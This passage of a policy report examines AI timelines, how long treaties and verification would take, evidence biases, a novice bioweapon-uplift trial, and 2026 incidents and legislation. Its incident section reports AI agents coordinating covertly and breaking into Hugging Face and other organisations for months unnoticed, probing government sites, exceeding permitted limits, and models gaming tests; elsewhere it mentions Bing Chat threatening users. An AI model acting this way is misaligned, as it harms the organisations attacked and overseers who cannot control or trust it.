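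The group had been less certain in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, at the time gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even in his version of the group's model, there was less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

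Other forecasters expected much slower progress, though they answered before METR's assessment appeared. In July 2026, the combined estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a survey from April and May, found that experts gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100.

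| Forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
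| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread, since an AI that can do research may not be able to do every office job. But the institute's milestone is close to the AI Futures Project's idea of automating all white-collar work, and their dates are still about twenty years apart, so the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

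### When an early start changes the outcome

The date when powerful AI arrives is not the same as the warning time. Suppose the harm is H years away, persuasive evidence will appear in E years, and the response takes R years. Governments that start now will be in time if R is no more than H. Governments that wait for the evidence have only H − E years, so an early start makes the difference between success and failure when:

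H − E < R ≤ H

The examples below count from December 2026, use the ozone response's 43 months for R, and assume that the harm arrives with the milestone.

If the harm comes in 2027, a rule that takes 43 months would be too late even if governments started today, because it would not take effect until July 2030. People who expect harm that soon need something faster than a treaty. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, which would in effect make H larger, followed by an international agreement. Thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, also wants a pause.

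If the harm comes in October 2032, governments that start now have more than two years to spare. They can wait for evidence and still finish in time only if it persuades them by March 2029.

If the AI arrives in 2050 and rules take four years to make, lawmakers can wait until 2046 to start. Someone who expects the first convincing evidence in 2049 should still want them to start before it appears. A late arrival date is therefore a good reason not to hurry today, but it doesn't show that there will be enough warning.

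The lead-time argument is most persuasive to people who think the harm is several years away, expect clear evidence only shortly before it happens, and think the remedy is a treaty with inspections. It is weak for people who expect years of smaller accidents to convince governments to act before then, or who think a simple reporting law would be enough. It is also weak if the main obstacle is that rivals don't want an agreement, as happened with the Baruch Plan.

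### How long an AI agreement might take

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) estimates how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement restricting dangerous training runs, counting from a "risk awareness moment", when concern becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible. Guest expected this to take about four years and was 90% confident that it would take between two and eight.

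The estimate starts from five groups of earlier agreements.

| Type of agreement | Average years of negotiation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on important categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 9.4 | 20% |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
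| Those on security that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it slightly, mainly because frightened leaders would probably negotiate faster. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be about 3.3 years.

The four-year estimate applies only to cases where negotiations would succeed if no catastrophe came first. Guest thought such success was about 40% likely after a risk awareness moment, even with advocates pushing hard. If four years is the median, governments would sign an agreement within that time in only about half of those cases, or about 20 of every 100 risk awareness moments.

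Guest gave a 70% chance that countries would put the agreement into force, or mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing. The main reason for a longer delay would be that the countries didn't trust each other and still had to build complicated ways to verify compliance.

The most detailed estimates of how long that would take come from two studies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that countries could check compliance with rules on AI development in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One of their plans requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors could verify computations without seeing the secrets in them. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that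 developers could spread a training run over many small data centres.

| What the agreement does | Could countries verify it at the time of the study? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Prepares for emergencies involving AI computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulates weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

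Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that most methods need years of research. But inspectors could start almost immediately with simple ones, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their report recommends starting the research now, since countries could then verify an agreement more reliably and at lower cost.

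The simple methods require one country to let another's inspectors into its data centres. Governments could save years of engineering by accepting more intrusion, but they may take just as long to agree to it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why better technology may not remove this problem. Data that reveal a forbidden training run may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. If the country shares less data for that reason, the other side becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access. Engineers can measure how likely a monitoring system is to miss a violation, but politicians have to decide how much risk to accept.

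The order of the work can matter as much as the length of each part. If negotiations take four years and the verification system takes three, governments that do both at once could have a working agreement after four years. Governments that design the system only after signing would need seven. If AI left them five years, only the first group would be ready in time. Starting the engineering even earlier would not by itself shorten the four years of negotiations, but it might make agreement easier. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

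### No single date of arrival

Critics of such comparisons can object that powerful AI will not arrive on a particular day, so nobody can measure the time left before it. Thezvi similarly complains that people who discuss timelines often mean different milestones.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two events that people often treat as one. AI may soon automate AI research completely, and progress may then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. METR's assessment moved Davidson strongly toward expecting the first soon, but only moderately toward expecting the second. Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI, but developers may lack the computing power to run all the experiments. If so, the second event could come long after the first.

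The objection is a good reason not to use one date for every rule. A law against AI-assisted hacking and a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence deal with different harms, so each needs its own estimate of the warning time. We can still compare each estimate with the time it would take to put that law or treaty in place.

Gradual progress may give more warning of a danger because people see weaker versions of it first. But it may also leave governments without an obvious moment to act, since each new model is only somewhat more dangerous than the last. Governments then start responding late, even though the evidence has been building up for years.

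### Whether old treaties are a guide

Governments may be able to act faster than their past response times suggest. Many treaties took years because nobody was in a hurry. If leaders believed a catastrophe was close, they might act through executive agreements and emergency orders and work out the details later. National laws also avoid negotiations with other countries, although legislation can still be slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

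Rules for AI could also take longer. Daley points out that some arms control agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept limits. The methods for verifying limits on AI are also mostly new. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley thinks that would be too long for AI.

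Fear probably speeds up some stages more than others. Frightened leaders can sign an agreement within days, as they did in Moscow in 1963 after years of talks, but they can't install tamper-proof monitors on millions of chips that quickly unless someone has already designed and tested the monitors.

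## How evidence of AI danger arrives, and whether governments act on it

Warning time and response time both start when governments find the evidence persuasive. That can take months or years, depending on who collects the evidence, what they publish and how much proof officials ask for.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of how they affect society. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious dangers. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policy and leaves that decision to governments.

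Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, this dilemma would exist even if AI became no harder to control as it spread, because developers release new models before researchers have finished studying the old ones.

The quality of the evidence also varies. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, while researchers studying dangers that may come with future capabilities rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Testing has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. Some evidence may get worse if models get better at recognising tests, although people who want to wait usually expect the evidence to improve with time.

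### Biases in the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand strong evidence before acting will consistently neglect certain risks, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that Microsoft launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

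Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can quickly find out whether a model insults a group, but its subtler prejudices are harder to detect and often survive the training that removes the insults. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

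Much of the research comes from the industry that governments might regulate. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a finding that most computer science academics have worked for or received money from a big technology company.

Biases can also exaggerate danger. Groups that study AI catastrophes may raise more money when catastrophe seems likely, and a company may want customers to think its product is extraordinarily powerful. Casper and colleagues say little about this. Their argument is a good reason to seek evidence from independent sources, but it doesn't show that the true danger is larger than the published evidence suggests.

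*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to US federal agencies. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, so they were not overwhelming officials with technical material. But the study could not count the test results that companies kept to themselves, or what lobbyists said in private.

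### Tobacco, oil and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues compare some of today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes both industries' campaigns in more detail.

Several studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. One, published by the American Cancer Society in 1954, found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Cigarette companies confirmed the harm in their own research, but in public they stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first regulation, in 1966, required only one line on each packet saying that smoking might be hazardous to health, and companies had lobbied against anything stronger.

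S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign, later broke with the company. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Oil companies also knew about a danger long before governments acted on it. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 an engineer warned the institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk and promoted more use of fossil fuels.

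In both cases companies held some of the best evidence and kept it from the public, so it took longer to persuade governments. DuPont, by contrast, agreed to give up CFCs within days of getting strong evidence, but CFCs were a small part of its business, while cigarettes were the tobacco companies' main product. A frontier AI company is more like a tobacco company in this respect, although Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

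These cases show that people can misuse demands for evidence, but not whether a particular demand is unreasonable. Casper and colleagues print three quotations and ask readers to guess which come from the AI debate and which from the tobacco and climate debates. The quotations sound alike, but someone asking for proof of an imaginary danger would use the same words. The tobacco and climate cases are famous because the dangers turned out to be real, so a fair comparison would also include false alarms, such as the early fears about GPT-2 that Casado mentions.

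### What the two sides agree on

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, makes the opposing case. As Casper and colleagues quote it, the article says that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This applies the option-value argument to rules that are hard to undo.

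The article proposes four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues find these easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. They also object that the article did not disclose the business ties of five of its authors.

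Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which Governor Newsom had requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report was published on 17 June 2025. Its broad view of evidence includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and comparisons with past technologies. According to the report, nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

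One of the report's historical cases is the internet. Researchers were already describing security weaknesses in computer systems in 1976, when the network served a small and trusted community. In 1988 a student released a program intended to count the machines on the internet. Within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them, and he could not stop it. Policymakers responded to single incidents without reforming the underlying design, and many of the flaws remained when the internet became a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to set good rules does not last forever.

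Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning a type of model. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments.

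The California report recommends several of the same measures: more public information about models, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. So the two camps disagree less about what to do next than their slogans suggest. Both want governments to collect evidence actively, and neither thinks officials must wait for a catastrophe before acting.

They differ more over how much proof a heavier rule needs, and neither gives a figure. Newsom had not given one in his veto message either, and his experts told him which kinds of evidence to consider but not how much would justify a ban or a licence. The two kinds of rules can also be hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues plausibly call the cost of registering a model practically negligible. An independent risk assessment costs more and needs qualified assessors, which is partly why Ball considered compulsory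 audits premature.

### Eight months for one trial

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because test scores had left them unable to rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a set of questions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, so researchers set up an experiment.

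Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants tried five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

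The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference.

A null result like this does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected about 40% of participants to succeed with AI and 19% without it, but so few succeeded that the trial lost much of its power to detect an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The results are consistent with AI making success up to 2.6 times as likely, or with AI reducing the chance of success by three-quarters.

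Other measures leaned towards a small benefit. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. People with AI got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

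| Claim | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| Models from mid-2025 made typical novices five times as likely to succeed | No, it is strong evidence against this |
| Those models gave novices no help | No, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit |
| High scores on written tests can overstate practical help | Yes, for novices |
| Models from 2026 are safe in this respect | No, the trial did not test them |
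| A skilled biologist would gain little from AI | No, the participants were beginners |

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then the companies had released newer models. The researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. If capabilities in biology doubled every four months, as METR's time horizon for software tasks roughly did, they would have grown about fourfold between the first session and publication. Nobody knows whether they did, because few experiments measure how much models help with practical laboratory work.

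Critics of early rules can fairly say that the trial vindicates their doubts about alarming test scores. Supporters can reply that a government that insisted on this kind of proof would always be regulating models that companies had already replaced. The trial proves neither danger nor safety, so what officials do next depends on which of the two they think should be proved.

### The incidents of 2026

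In the summer of 2026, AI systems caused real harm outside their developers' laboratories. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

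Roughly 700 AI agents that were supposed to work separately during a test of their hacking ability found a way to communicate and coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone noticing, and that some of OpenAI's internal data ended up on the public internet. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

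OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them METR staff members and the third a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had six days on site, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted them to the week of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers used AI to help analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist said the AI was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations of their own behaviour.

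This resembles the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues describe, but it is much more than Microsoft published about Bing Chat. OpenAI released a 38-page account of the whole two months, and METR's report is 91 pages long. The public learned a lot because OpenAI chose to cooperate.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The first of these tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Access to a Medicare portal in June also became public only in September.

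Evidence from these incidents therefore reached governments weeks or months late. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that companies could still choose whether to report such events. A legal duty to report would help only once a company knows what has happened. OpenAI could not have reported in May what it discovered in July, so a government that wants early evidence also needs developers to monitor their own systems well.

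### How companies and governments responded

Some developers slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

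In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

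On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI promised to match it. A company can let in evaluators on its own, but it can't slow the whole industry unless its competitors agree, and they may be unwilling.

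Within days of the incidents, President Trump rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). His administration had taken a similar position in February, when the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

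Members of Congress were quicker to propose laws than to pass them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

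By mid-September, senators had also proposed another kill-switch bill, a general safety bill and a ban on superintelligence. None had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call reported no consensus in Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

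The president did support some voluntary measures. On 25 September, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

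| Response | Time after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 2 days | Only if it becomes law |
| OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 4 weeks | No |
| METR publishes its investigation | 5 weeks | No |
| United States and China agree to a dialogue | 9 weeks | No |
| White House accord | 10 weeks | No |

### After the November elections

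The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

That figure is weak evidence of fear of frontier AI, because the question combined it with data centers, and many voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and other permits that includes protection from data centers' electricity costs. People can see a data center and its effect on their bills, but few had noticed anything when agents broke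 into Hugging Face.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

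People who distrust early rules can cite this example, since the bill seems not to cover the harm even though legislators had evidence of it. But it also weakens the case for waiting, because the sponsors wrote the bill after the harm had appeared. They introduced it two days after the disclosure, and METR did not publish its findings for another month. A committee can still correct the definition.

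The new majority makes a federal law more likely, but Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted for it. Crowell & Moring expect both parties to support some rules for frontier models but consider the scope and timing uncertain. The Democrats had not yet agreed whether to create a special committee on AI, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders opposed one to protect their own authority.

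### Ball's conditions after the incidents

Ball argued in 2024 that waiting would be dangerous only if models suddenly became capable of causing a catastrophe, nobody controlled them properly, and governments stayed indifferent. The events of 2026 offer a partial test of all three conditions.

His doubts about the first look reasonable so far. The published accounts describe breached systems and exposed data, but nothing close to the $500 million in damage he had in mind. Smaller harms came before any catastrophe, as someone who wants to wait for evidence would hope. But one series of incidents does not show that every AI danger will give such a warning. A person who used AI to make a biological weapon might succeed without any smaller attack beforehand.

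The second condition came closer to being met than Ball expected. He had thought that companies with closed models would detect misuse by watching their customers. At OpenAI, agents caused harm for two months before anyone realised, and no customer was involved because the company was running the agents in its own tests. The failures at Anthropic were of the same kind. In their favour, both companies stopped the activity once they found it, told the public, and then held back some of their work.

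On the third, Ball was right that policymakers would not be indifferent. A bill appeared within two days, two rival governments agreed within ten weeks to talk about AI, and voters took an interest. The US government had also shown, when it used export controls against Anthropic earlier, that it could act quickly under existing powers.

But concern did not produce a binding federal rule by the end of November. Congress had bills before it, the president opposed regulation, and an election took up the autumn. Evidence may persuade a congressman in July without persuading the president by December. If a law eventually passed, the government's response time would be much longer counted from when the congressman was persuaded than from when the president was.

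Ball was thinking of 6 to 18 months of inaction. If that period started with OpenAI's disclosure, it would end between January 2027 and January 2028, and Congress could still pass a law before then. Until it does, companies can withdraw the main restraints adopted since July whenever they choose.

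## How AI laws written early have fared

By the end of November 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed binding laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. These laws allow a first test of the predictions that early rules miss their target and that governments which start late run out of time.

### The EU's first draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) gives its aim as addressing the risks of "specific uses of AI". The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and required strict testing and documentation for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, but left most other software alone.

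Under the European Commission's proposed AI Act, a system's level of risk depended mainly on its intended purpose. That works for a program that sorts job applications, but a company that sells a large language model doesn't decide whether customers use it to write poems or to reject applicants. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that OpenAI had released GPT-3, a leading language model with no intended purpose, ten months before the proposal. The Commission had chosen its approach in a policy paper of February 2020 and kept it. According to Boine and Rolnick, European lawmakers were thinking of statistical software such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending and which treated Black defendants unfairly.

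The Commission overlooked a technology that already existed, so its mistake doesn't quite fit the hypotheticals objection. Congress did much the same in 1992, when its home-taping law left out ordinary computers. The Commission's attempt to plan for the future did not go well either. A European Parliament summary of the proposal mentions a "single future-proof definition of AI", but legislators had produced two more definitions within 26 months.

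### Rewriting the Act after ChatGPT

Boine and Rolnick write that after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, European policymakers realised that the Act had a significant gap and added rules for general-purpose AI late in the process. Some of them seem to have noticed the gap earlier. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on its version of the Act on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* lists provisions on general-purpose AI among the Council's additions, and six days was too short a time to draft them. BSA, a software industry group, had already objected to such provisions in 2022. Its *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* calls them "a fundamental departure from the original structure" of the Act.

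The release of ChatGPT turned this drafting problem into a major political dispute. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with separate rules for the large models behind such products. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that several governments, including those of France and Germany, challenged Parliament's position that autumn, and that general-purpose AI was one of the most controversial subjects. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

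The final text regulates general-purpose models regardless of their intended purpose. Developers must document how they built the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal | Years since ChatGPT |
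|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| High-risk duties apply to AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

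The AI Act will have taken seven years and three months from its proposal until the last duty in the table takes effect. The Commission's enforcement powers began 44 months after ChatGPT's release, which is about the time between the ozone-hole paper and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force.

Critics of early rules can argue that the Commission spent its first year and a half on a draft based on the wrong idea. Boine and Rolnick compare the later additions to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

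People who favour an early start can reply that the draft gave legislators something to amend. Duties for general-purpose models began just over 51 months after the Commission proposed its bill. If the Commission had proposed a new bill on the day ChatGPT appeared and it had moved at the same pace, those duties would have begun in March 2027, 19 months later than they did. Drafting the bill would have added to the delay.

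This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a short bill on general-purpose models alone might have passed faster than a law that covers everything from policing to toys. The benefit also came from having committees, negotiators and a procedure already at work, so it would have been much the same with a worse first draft.

Gstrein and colleagues describe the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. That is only partly true of its rules for general-purpose AI. Legislators were responding to products that millions of people already used, but they also required developers to look for catastrophic dangers that nobody had yet observed.

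### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay after industry complained repeatedly about late technical standards and the cost of compliance, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

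The Act sets general requirements, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose. A standard turns such requirements into procedures that engineers can follow. Once the Commission has officially listed a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. If there is no standard, each company has to work out what is good enough without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

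Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. They missed their autumn 2025 deadline for the standards, and the Commission then missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports. The blogger adamleonsmith, in *What happened*, attributes the late standards partly to their complexity and the standards bodies' limited resources. The committee was also unusually large and had to reach consensus, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work.

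In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well, and left comments from that consultation for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). An important standard on how companies should manage quality was ready in July 2026. The Commission officially listed it on 14 October, ten weeks after the duties were originally due to begin (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

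The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the delay, attributes it to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, denied that the EU was backing down. But technology companies had also lobbied for easier rules, and Washington had raised concerns, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The official explanation is still credible. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*.

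Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, was disappointed for the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

The delay will have effects after 2027 because of an exemption for older systems. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies another 12 to 16 months to put such systems on the market.

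The Act's high-risk rules offer little evidence about the danger of regulating technology that doesn't exist yet, since companies were already selling hiring software in 2021. They do show how long a law can take to have any effect after legislators pass it. The rules took 3.3 years to go from proposal to entry into force, and nobody has to follow them until 3.3 to 4 years after that.

The postponement went much faster, taking eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force on 27 July 2026 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). While negotiating it, Parliament and the Council also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They could respond quickly to a harm that people had already seen because a law was in place and a bill to amend it was under negotiation. However, relaxing a deadline and banning something that few people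 defend are easier than agreeing on new duties for a powerful industry.

### Thresholds in computing power

Legislators also needed a way to decide which general-purpose models should face the strictest rules. Several chose the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas it learns what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. A high threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. For a typical language model, a common estimate is:

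operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as an updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports to the government above a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold.

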